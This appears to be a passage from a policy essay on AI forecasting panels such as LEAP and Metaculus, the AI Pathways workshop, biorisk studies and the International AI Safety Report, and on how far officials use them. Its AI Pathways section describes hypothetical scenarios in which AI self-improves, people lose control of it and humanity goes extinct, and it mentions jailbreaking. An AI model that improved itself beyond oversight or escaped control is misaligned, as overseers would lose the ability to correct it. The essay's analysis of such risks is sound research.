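Rosenberg makes the strongest claim of contact with officials. He says that the institute has advised senior US national security officials and given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but that confidentiality prevents him from giving many details. He was describing the institute's work as a whole, and did not say that any of these presentations was about LEAP. He named ForecastBench as an example of a project that had interested senior national security officials.

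LEAP has therefore reached the second level of uptake, delivery to officials, only if at least one of those presentations covered it, and the evidence for that is the institute's own account. No department or legislator appears to have cited a LEAP median when explaining a policy, and nobody in government has publicly credited the panel with affecting a decision. Officials can read every result on LEAP's website and may have done so without leaving a record.

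The press has been quicker to use the results. The Economist covered the launch, and the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) learned about the panel from that article.

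## Metaculus and the date of general AI

LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was November 2030. Much of this 20-year gap probably comes from differences in how the two questions were worded. LEAP also chooses its experts, while anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains.

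### From a crowd to one number

On a Metaculus question about a date, a forecaster draws a curve that spreads her probability over the years. She can combine up to five curves, which helps if she expects either a breakthrough soon or a long wait. The site merges everyone's curves into one, and the headline date is the point that divides the combined probability in half. Some of that probability can lie beyond the end of the scale. In August 2025, the crowd's forecast on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) included a 2.3% chance of a date after 2200.

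Recent forecasts count for more than old ones. Suppose five people answer a yes/no question with 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The ordinary median is 40%. If the people who answered 60% and 70% did so this week, and their forecasts count three times as much as the others, the median becomes 60%. The weighting keeps the median up to date when many members have stopped paying attention, but it gives extra influence to whoever has forecast recently.

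Metaculus's median forecast can change even when no forecaster has changed their mind. In an example from the site, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. If Bailey withdraws her forecast, the median drops to 50%. The site showed about 1,900 forecasters on the "first general AI system" question in October 2026, but a smaller group of recent visitors probably had most of the influence on the predicted date. AI systems also forecast on the site, but the standard figure excludes them.

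Metaculus also offers clients a panel of Pro forecasters, chosen from its most accurate members. They were still beating individual AI systems in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Clients have to decide how much skill to pay for. One reader of *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, which compares the whole crowd with a few selected forecasters, described the choice as one between five very good people at $200 an hour and 200 anonymous people who would work for very little. At that rate, $20,000 would buy 20 hours from each of the five, perhaps enough for a handful of difficult questions. The two famous dates for general AI come from the whole crowd, not the Pros.

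### What counts as general AI

Both questions list four abilities that a single AI system must have. The first was originally called Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Metaculus later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI". In the original wording, the criteria for that question compare with those for the first general AI system as follows:

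| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chat programs | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU |
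| Mathematics or programming | Match a 75th-percentile student on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions |

The system must also be "unified", so combining a chess program, a chatbot and a robot controller would not qualify. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

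The car is a large part of the reason the second date is later. An AI that could do every office job would not qualify on Metaculus if it could not operate a robot, but it could count as AGI under LEAP's definition, which concerns non-physical work. A system that passed the exams, fooled the judges and built the car would qualify on Metaculus, but it would not meet LEAP's definition if it could not do most jobs.

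The Turing tests cause a different problem, because a judge can often identify even a highly intelligent commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids. Passing might require a company to build a system that pretends to be human, which few customers want. Someone would also have to have the same system play an old video game. The forecast dates therefore depend partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to run the tests.

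Nobody has to run the tests if the developer makes a "confident credible statement" that its system would pass. The criteria for the first general AI system, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, also let the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote. The weaker question has a similar procedure, and Metaculus lists its author only as Anthony. He is probably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk that later worked with Metaculus on forecasts about AI policy. An official who relied on the forecast date would also be relying on the judgement of a small committee that has not yet met.

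Another of the site's questions shows how much wording matters. In October 2026 the crowd expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI, according to Metaculus. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. An official who put the three figures on one timeline would have superintelligence arriving before any AI had passed the tests with the model Ferrari. Medians do not add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so individual forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves.

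### How the dates have moved

The two medians have moved as follows:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| February 2021 | 2036 | |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
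| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2021 figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The 2020, 2022 and 2023 figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The February 2026 figure comes from a copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The others come from Metaculus, including its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) for early 2025.

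The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was released, when the dates became about 17 and 26 years earlier. Before that, Metaculus' crowd had agreed closely with the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose median was 2060 for a similar AI that had to learn an Atari game instead of building a car. The Decoder's headline left out the weaker question's criteria, using "human-like AI" for a system that could pass the four tests in the first column.

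From August 2025 to July 2026, the Metaculus crowd's median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although AI was improving quickly. The passage of time alone can explain a shift in this direction. In August 2025 the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between those points puts about 36% of the probability before late July 2026. The question was still open then, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else would rule out the dates that had passed and scale up the remaining 64% proportionally. The new median would be the date by which the original forecast had reached 68%, around the middle of 2029.

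The median in July 2026 was August 2028. The passage of time alone should have moved the date more than two years later, but it moved by only 16 months. On balance, forecasters seem to have treated the year's news as a reason to expect the milestone sooner, even though their median date moved later. This calculation assumes that people rule out dates as they pass, and many probably don't.

The forecast date for the first general AI system also moved later, from April 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 that October. The passing of time without such a system explains less of this change, because the early 2025 forecast gave only a 25% chance of one arriving before October 2026. Either forecasters became more doubtful about robots and strict Turing tests, or the people visiting the question changed. Metaculus lets users vote on factors that would hasten or delay a milestone, but the votes are a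 poor guide to their reasoning, because in October 2025 the second most popular factor on the weaker question was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

Both dates then moved earlier between July and October 2026, by almost a year for weakly general AI and by about two years for the first general AI system. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score came out in those months and may have persuaded some forecasters, though neither question involves research mathematics. The crowd also became less uncertain about the date of the first general AI system. In August 2025, Metaculus showed the middle half of the crowd's probability running from November 2027 to December 2041. By October 2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

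The October 2026 forecast for weakly general AI had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, about a month earlier, so the crowd was giving a 25% chance that the event had already happened. Some of this must come from people who never updated their forecasts. But the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the ruling comes much later, so a past date can still be correct. A forecaster could reasonably believe that an existing model meets the criteria but that nobody has yet shown it.

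The wording has also changed. The original weaker question let a system train on fewer than ten SAT exams, but the 2026 version has no limit. Manifold's copy of the stronger question requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject, while the February 2026 wording requires only the 90% average. Both changes make the milestones easier to reach, so the forecasts in the table are not for exactly the same events.

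### How accurate it has been on AI

Neither question has resolved, but some earlier forecasts can be scored because their dates have passed. In 2023 the crowd gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by January 2026. In early 2025 it gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 10 October 2026. Treated as yes/no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.06, which could change if Metaculus later rules that an earlier system qualified. This is weak evidence that the crowd's forecasts were too early, or at least not too late.

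Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It makes sense for officials to correct for this by moving forecasts of benchmark scores earlier, since companies publish those scores as soon as they have a good result. The same correction is risky for Metaculus' two milestones, because a model could be capable enough for years before anyone tested it on all four abilities.

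Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions. The discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives average Brier scores, across all questions and the whole time they were open, of 0.127 for the crowd and 0.122 for a now-retired aggregate that weighted forecasters by track record. It also notes that the gap between the two methods can be much larger in some categories, such as AI. If so, track records matter more on AI questions than elsewhere, but the standard figure a department sees today ignores them.

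Easy questions improve such an average. In October 2025 the crowd gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim that year to have developed AGI. A forecast like that scores 0.0001 if no lab makes the claim, and a few dozen of them would make any platform look excellent. Steinhardt's comparison, in which Metaculus came first, was a harder test but covered only two AI benchmarks.

### Virginia's health department and other governments

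Metaculus's best-documented government client is the Virginia Department of Health, which wanted forecasts about Covid-19. The department's *Metaculus and VDH Launch the Keep Virginia Safe Forecasting Tournament* (2021) announced a competition on cases, vaccines and public health measures. Metaculus worked out the questions with leaders of the department's divisions. More than 100 people made over 4,000 forecasts in the first three months (Virginia Department of Health, 2021).

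Over a year, 224 forecasters made 14,937 predictions, which the site turned into 86 combined forecasts. Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II* describes the results as early-warning signals for the department and its partners in the state. The University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute, which ran the state's epidemic models, joined the second tournament in January 2023. Metaculus' *Announcing Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023) says that the forecasts had informed Covid-19 modelling and planning since 2021, and offers $20,000 in prizes for another year. Metaculus later told participants that the tournament would continue but that it would no longer share the data with the department.

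Virginia clearly reached the first two levels of uptake, since the state's health department requested forecasts and Metaculus delivered them. The Virginia Department of Health's website, in *Foresight & Analytics*, also describes the partnership as an improvement to the department's ability to look ahead. No official seems to have linked a particular decision to the forecasts, though the department has made such a link for other work. Its *Modeling and Foresight Report* (2023) says that a RAND researcher and the university's models were "instrumental" in the decision to pause the building of field hospitals, which saved the state a substantial sum. That decision appears to date from the start of the pandemic, before the state began working with Metaculus.

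No agency, in Virginia or elsewhere, appears to have commissioned an AI question from Metaculus, and there is no known briefing of officials on its AI dates. The closest thing to an official citation is a 2023 remark by the British Government Office for Science about unnamed prediction platforms. If that remark referred to Metaculus, the site's AGI forecasts reached the third level of uptake, official citation, without reaching the first two.

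An agency could use Metaculus without leaving a public record. Any member can propose a public question, but members can also create a private one and invite up to 19 other people to forecast on it. A small policy team could use private questions to run its own forecasts on AI at almost no cost, though with at most 20 forecasters per question instead of a crowd. Metaculus also sells private versions of the platform to organisations.

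On the public Metaculus site, the questions closest to officials' work attract few forecasters. As of October 2026, 1,900 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system. Only 97 had forecast whether a government project would build the first AGI, and they put the chance at 11%. Only 28 had forecast the share of Americans who would have jobs five years after AGI. Their median was 39.7%, compared with an actual share of roughly 60% in recent years, and the middle half of their probability ran from 17.7% to 55.6%. A finance ministry would probably care more about the employment forecast than about the date.

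## Forecasts of what a policy would achieve

A finance minister who knows when AGI is likely to arrive still has to decide what to do about it. Forecasters can help with two conditional forecasts, the probability of some harm if the government adopts a measure and the probability if it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they put the chance of a major AI accident at 5% if companies need a licence to train the largest models and at 8% if they don't. If an accident would cost £100 billion, the licences would prevent £3 billion of expected losses, which the minister can compare with the cost of the scheme.

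Rosenberg says that, in the Forecasting Research Institute's experience, such forecasts are often the most helpful to decision-makers. They are also easy to misread, because the difference between the two probabilities may not be due to the policy.

### When danger prompts the policy

Governments often regulate because they are already worried. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be highly dangerous over the next few years, and that a licensing law would halve the chance of a major accident whether it does or not. The other invented numbers are:

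| | AI is highly dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that this is so | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the government passes the law | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 15% | 1% |

The chance that the law passes is 12% + 8% = 20%. If it passes, there is a 60% chance that AI is highly dangerous, so the chance of an accident is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 1% = 9.4%. If it does not pass, there is only a 10% chance that AI is highly dangerous, so the chance of an accident is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. Passing the law regardless of the danger would halve the risk, from 7.6% to 3.8%. But an official who compared the two forecasts would conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk, even though both forecasts are correct.

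The gap can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A government that licenses AI companies may be better than others at inspecting laboratories and handling emergencies, and in a simple comparison the benefits of that general competence would look like effects of the licences.

Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. In a market conditional on a measure, the exchange cancels all trades if the government does not adopt it. A trader who understood the example perfectly would still value a contract that pays $1 if an accident happens at 9.4 cents in the market conditional on the law passing and 4.8 cents in the market conditional on it failing, because those are the true chances. Rosenberg lists the lack of a good way to collect causal policy forecasts as one weakness of prediction markets.

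A panel's staff can avoid much of the problem by specifying how dangerous AI is and then asking for forecasts with and without the law, or by asking forecasters to imagine that the government decided at random whether to pass it. Neither method produces an estimate of the law's effect that anyone can score, because the government either passes the law or doesn't, so at least one forecast in each pair is void.

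### AI Pathways

AI Pathways, a project of Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, provides a real example of forecasters expecting danger to lead to policy. The organisers designed it to support US policymakers, and in spring 2023 they held a two-day workshop for about 20 Metaculus Pro forecasters and specialists in AI technology and policy. According to Will Aldred's report for Metaculus, participants put the chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training AI by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and at 10% if it did not. Many reasoned that a warning shot would win support for policies that were not politically feasible at the time.

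If the chance of such a catastrophe was 25%, for example, one would have happened in half of the futures with limits on computing power and in about a fifth of those without, even if the limits had no effect. The threshold for a moderate catastrophe was also fairly low. A disaster counted if it led a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern publicly. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

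The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. These differed in how suddenly AI advanced, whether one developer or several led, and how far companies and countries cooperated:

- The Pause Perdures, in which society limits AI to roughly the level of GPT-5 after some minor disasters
- Gatekeeper, in which an international body controls one arguably superintelligent system and prevents rivals
- Accelerando, Diminuendo, in which competing companies' systems bring prosperity, people delegate more and more decisions to them, and the human population is falling sharply by 2030
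- Crash on Takeoff, in which a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, people lose control of it, and humanity is extinct by 2030

Specialists listed and ranked the developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the roughly twenty most important, the organisers and specialists identified possible US policies and agreements between companies, then wrote forecasting questions about them. Many of these questions were about whether a policy would change the outcome, unlike Foretell's questions about metrics.

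Participants were most optimistic about two policies. One would restrict the use of a model's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, so that AI agents could not call on their own model to improve themselves. The other was a set of export controls that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release an open-source model above a stated level of capability. The workshop's median forecasts were:

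| Measure | Chance of the measure by 2027 | Outcome | Without the measure | With the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API restrictions | 7% | AI agents improve their own software | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% | AI agents improve their own software | 90% | 60% |
| Limits on computing power | 15% | More than ten leading developers in 2030 | 51% | 68% |

The forecasts for API restrictions are hard to reconcile. Participants put the chance of API restrictions at 7% and the chance of both API restrictions and export controls at 5%, which leaves 2% for API restrictions alone. If the chance of self-improvement is 60% with both measures and averages 67% across all cases with API restrictions, it must be about 85% with API restrictions alone, hardly better than doing nothing. Participants probably didn't mean to imply this. Only five or six people answered a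 typical question, and different people may have answered these two. But an official choosing a policy would need to know whether API restrictions work alone.

The outcome is also less alarming than it sounds, because it concerned agents that improve their "wrapper", the software around the language model, not the model itself. Halving the chance of this outcome would not necessarily halve the chance of a catastrophe.

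The low probability of adoption matters too. Suppose API restrictions cause the whole 23-point gap, and a campaign could raise their chance of adoption from 7% to 27%. The campaign would then reduce the chance of self-improvement by 0.2 × 23, or 4.6 points. A policy with a smaller effect but a better chance of adoption might be a better use of the campaigners' time.

Participants thought limits on computing power would stop the top companies from racing ahead, which would keep more developers near the front and might intensify competition. The group that discussed this side effect still thought slower progress would probably outweigh the extra competition. Conditional forecasts are well suited to questions about side effects, since advocates of a policy rarely mention its drawbacks.

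Two of the workshop's other forecasts can now be checked. Participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. This has happened if open-weight models count, since they now trail the best closed models by little. Participants also gave a 15% chance that the government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden imposed such a requirement by executive order in October 2023, within months of the workshop, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants may therefore have underestimated how soon the United States would act, depending on the question's exact criteria. The questions did not cover repeal.

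There is no public record that a US agency requested the forecasts or that the organisers briefed any officials on them. Despite its intended audience, AI Pathways has not been shown to have reached even the lowest level of uptake.

### AI and biological risk

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which handled the confusion between policy and danger better. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

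The panelists estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary, gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
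| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening by suppliers | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers to the questions about AI's capabilities. An annual risk of 0.3% means about one epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths every 330 years, and 1.5% means one every 67 years. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least about 1,200 expected deaths a year.

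Under the safeguards, AI companies would prevent "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into breaking its rules, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine-tenths of the forecast increase in risk. Both forecasts assumed that AI had given half of non-experts the same dangerous ability, so the gap between them cannot arise simply because governments act when AI is more capable. The gap may still partly reflect other differences, because governments that have all agreed to screening probably cooperate better in other ways too.

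A government that can impose only one of the measures should not expect the full reduction. The institute also says the safeguards on AI include a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, meaning the public cannot download them. Because open-weight models are so close behind, a rule that covers only the most advanced models might not protect anyone for long.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities they were asked about between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the top virologists as of April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel later made the same kind of underestimate about programming and mathematics.

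Conditional forecasts are partly protected from such mistakes, because an official who distrusts the panel's dates can still use its estimate of the risk once a capability exists. o3's result also makes it possible to check whether panelists update as their conditional forecasts imply. A panelist who had put the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passed the test, should have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5% once AI had passed it.

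The institute's follow-up suggests that people may not have changed their forecasts that much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was public. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This is weak evidence because the panel was different. The middle half of the forecasts also spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

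The follow-up's main purpose was to predict the results of a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use the LLMs available in summer 2025.

| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
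| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77, so LLMs made no detectable difference. A rough 95% interval for their effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. This excludes a 15-point gain, which is the difference between the panel's two medians, but a modest benefit remains possible.

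Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical help to beginners. Both errors matter because officials may be tempted to write policies that take effect when a model reaches a certain score. Superforecasters came closest to the result and virologists were furthest from it, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues caution that one trial cannot settle whether forecasting skill matters more than expertise.

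Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute also asked the forecasters how the results of future trials would change their forecasts. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded with LLMs, it would rise to 1.3%. A government could use these answers to decide in advance which trial result would trigger a review of safeguards. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices to succeed with LLMs in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so it is too early to say whether these forecasts are too low as well.

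Rosenberg says the institute has worked with AI companies and other bodies trying to manage biological and cyber risks, and he names the EU's code of practice for AI as one place where the problem arises. He believes the work has affected important decisions, but confidentiality again limits what he can say. He identifies effects on companies' scaling policies, which are their own rules about the safeguards they need before building more capable models. One reader replied that these policies are weak or ignored, so influencing them is not much of a success. For governments, the institute's account suggests that the research reached the second level of uptake, delivery to officials. It may also have reached the third, since Rosenberg says major reports for policymakers cite the institute's work. No official has publicly linked a decision to the study.

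### The unpublished work on cyber risk

The institute has completed private research on AI and cybersecurity and intends to publish some of it. Rosenberg's example of a useful conditional forecast is an estimate of how much various safeguards would reduce AI-related cyber risk, so the private work may include such estimates. Unless such estimates are published, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards the forecasters favour or how accurate the forecasters have been.

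The Forecasting Research Institute's public forecasts of cybercrime losses, from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, compare different rates of AI progress, not different policies. The institute says losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2028, the figures were $35 billion and $50 billion.

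The gap between the 2026 forecasts also cannot all be an effect of AI progress in 2029, because later progress cannot cause earlier crimes. Experts must think that a world heading for rapid progress would already look different in 2026, perhaps because criminals would have better tools. The FBI's total for 2026 will therefore be slight evidence about whether rapid progress is coming, but it will not show what any safeguard would achieve.

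### Would the US government build the most advanced AI itself?

Safeguards imposed on AI companies may be of little use if the government is building the most advanced systems. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, asked how likely that is. They gathered six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy for a three-hour workshop.

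The questions concerned the first AI system to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, judges could test for this by comparing the work of research teams given ten weeks without modern AI with that of teams given one week with the new system. The government would count as leading the project only if it both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. Neither strict regulation nor a law requiring a company to hand over a copy would qualify.

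Participants began with a collection of 35 past American innovations. The share that came from government-led projects was 23% for earlier advances in AI, 40% for general-purpose technologies and 78% for megaprojects. Participants then gave estimates, discussed them and revised them, but did not have to agree on one number.

Assuming that the system first appears in the United States by 2035, their average forecast of a government-led project was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants divided the 34% among five forms:

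| Form of government-led project | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A consortium of laboratories led by the government | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

Participants put the chance that military or intelligence agencies would control the project at 46% if the government led it. Multiplying this by the forecast for a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of military or intelligence control. The 90% interval around the main forecast ran from 11% to 61% on average, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that policymakers should prepare for both public and private development. They compare their result with a Metaculus forecast of 13% for a government project, though the Metaculus question was about "transformative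 AI" and not this particular system.

Participants forecast what the government would do, not whether its actions would be wise. An official considering a national project would also want to know how likely a serious accident would be with and without government control. Those forecasts would be especially easy to misread. Participants thought military competition with China was one of the main reasons the government might step in, so a government project would be most likely when the danger was already high.

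As far as the public record shows, no government commissioned the workshop, and nobody has reported briefing officials on the results. There is therefore no evidence that officials have used the forecasts in any way.

### From five forecasts to 29 policy proposals

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which has a team of professional forecasters, tried to turn probabilities into advice that a minister could act on. In February 2026 it opened a competition and gave entrants five of its forecasts with detailed reasons. The forecasts looked 18 to 24 months ahead and, according to the Swift Centre, covered the autonomy of advanced AI, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market bubble, autonomous weapons, and biological threats involving LLMs.

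Entrants chose one forecast and wrote a short paper for a British secretary of state. They had to present up to three options with the costs and risks of each, recommend one, and explain where they disagreed with the forecasters. The aim was to give officials something close to the advice they would otherwise write themselves. The 29 entries included proposals on British doctrine for autonomous weapons and on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market. The judges had experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the United States.

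Swift Centre's *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy* describes policy as two predictions, one of what the future is likely to be and one of how an intervention would change it. The centre's professional forecasters made the first prediction for each topic, but the entrants, who were amateurs, estimated the effect of each option. The centre's forecasters could also have estimated the effects of the best proposal on each topic. With three options per proposal, this would have required no more than 15 pairs of conditional forecasts.

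The Swift Centre planned to work with the highest-rated entrants to get their advice to decision-makers. Its original announcement had promised to circulate the best entries to contacts in government departments, think tanks and funding bodies. It has not reported which officials, if any, received them. If a department did receive an entry, the competition would reach the second level of uptake, although the minister would be reading a competitor's advice based on a forecast, perhaps without the forecast's full reasoning.

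## Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report, central bank research and evidence to legislatures

The Swift Centre hoped its forecasts would reach ministers through advice from competition entrants. Officials more often learn about AI from expert assessments and research papers. Panel forecasts now appear in the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries back, and in a central bank's research series. A bill in the US Senate would require a government department to publish its own forecasts.

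### What the International AI Safety Report cites

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit started the *International AI Safety Report* to get a shared scientific account of what the most capable AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Britain and the EU, nominated advisers who commented on the drafts. The published list does not include the United States. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies.

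Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, lists forecasts first among the changes since the January 2025 edition. His foreword credits new work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD for "more specific scenarios and forecasts". The 2025 edition had already outlined possible trajectories for AI, and the new edition judges that events have mostly matched the rapid ones. This assessment is qualitative, so it cannot be compared with a panel's Brier score.

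The section on what AI may be able to do by 2030 cites people's forecasts four times, alongside trends that researchers have measured:

| Subject | Basis | Figure | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used to train the largest models | Trend, about five times a year | 125 times more by 2030 in one place, about 3,000 times in another | Key points and main text |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Trend, doubling every seven months | Several days by 2030 | Key points and main text |
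| Score on FrontierMath | LEAP | 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | Main text |
| Six years of AI progress in two years | Pilot study by METR | 20% chance (AI forecasting experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Main text |
| Self-driving vehicles | LEAP | Still "limited" in 2030 | Main text |
| AI's share of US electricity | LEAP | 7.4% at the end of 2030 | Technical supplement |

The report gives the measured trends more weight than the panels' forecasts. Both trends are among the key points at the start of the section, but none of the panels' figures are. The executive summary also bases its outlook on "current trends".

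Extending a trend also takes judgement. Fivefold annual growth produces a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five, so the two figures for computing power probably count from different starting dates. Readers could end up with estimates that differ by a factor of 25.

Officials who relied on the trend in task length would also have expected slower progress than occurred. Bengio and colleagues put the task length at about 30 minutes in late 2025. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach three hours around May 2027, but METR published a result of just over three hours in May 2026. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different editions of METR's measurements. LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

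The report also leaves out details of some of the panel's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe the FrontierMath problems as "undergraduate-level", but according to their technical supplement, about half require graduate-level knowledge and another quarter are research problems. An official could therefore take a score of 75% to be much less impressive than it is. The report gives no number for the forecast on self-driving vehicles, only the word "limited". That is a fair description of the one US ride-hailing trip in five that LEAP's median expert expected, but a transport department would plan differently if it knew this was a 74-fold increase.

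The METR pilot study adds the most, because it concerns something nobody has been able to measure. Forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024, which could happen if AI systems sped up AI research. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "minimal empirical understanding" of this feedback loop, so they have no trend to extend. They report that the estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. This is probably the superforecasters' figure, because the experts had started at 20%. Even then, the superforecasters thought such an acceleration unlikely, so better evidence about AI's research skills would not have settled their disagreement with people who expect one.

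The International AI Safety Report relies more on words when it discusses the risks themselves. It says some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. That discussion names no forecasting panel, although the 2022 tournament had put numbers on a closely related disagreement about the risk of extinction from AI. The sections on biological risk and jobs don't name one either. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and epidemics, was an informal reviewer, so at least one person involved knew that study's figures well. "Experts disagree" may be easier to publish than the tournament's estimates of 3% and 0.38% when the nominees of so many governments are commenting on the drafts.

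The forecasts have clearly reached the third level of uptake, citation, in a document that governments asked for, but the document is an independent assessment and does not state any government's policy. The advisers' comments on the drafts are also reasonable evidence of delivery, although nominees are not always officials. Josh Rosenberg, in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, lists the report as one of several major reports for policymakers that "prominently cite" the institute's research. That is a fair description of the foreword, but less so of the findings. Deleting all four forecasts would not change the key points or the range of possible futures. The main loss would be the only estimates of how likely a dramatic acceleration is.

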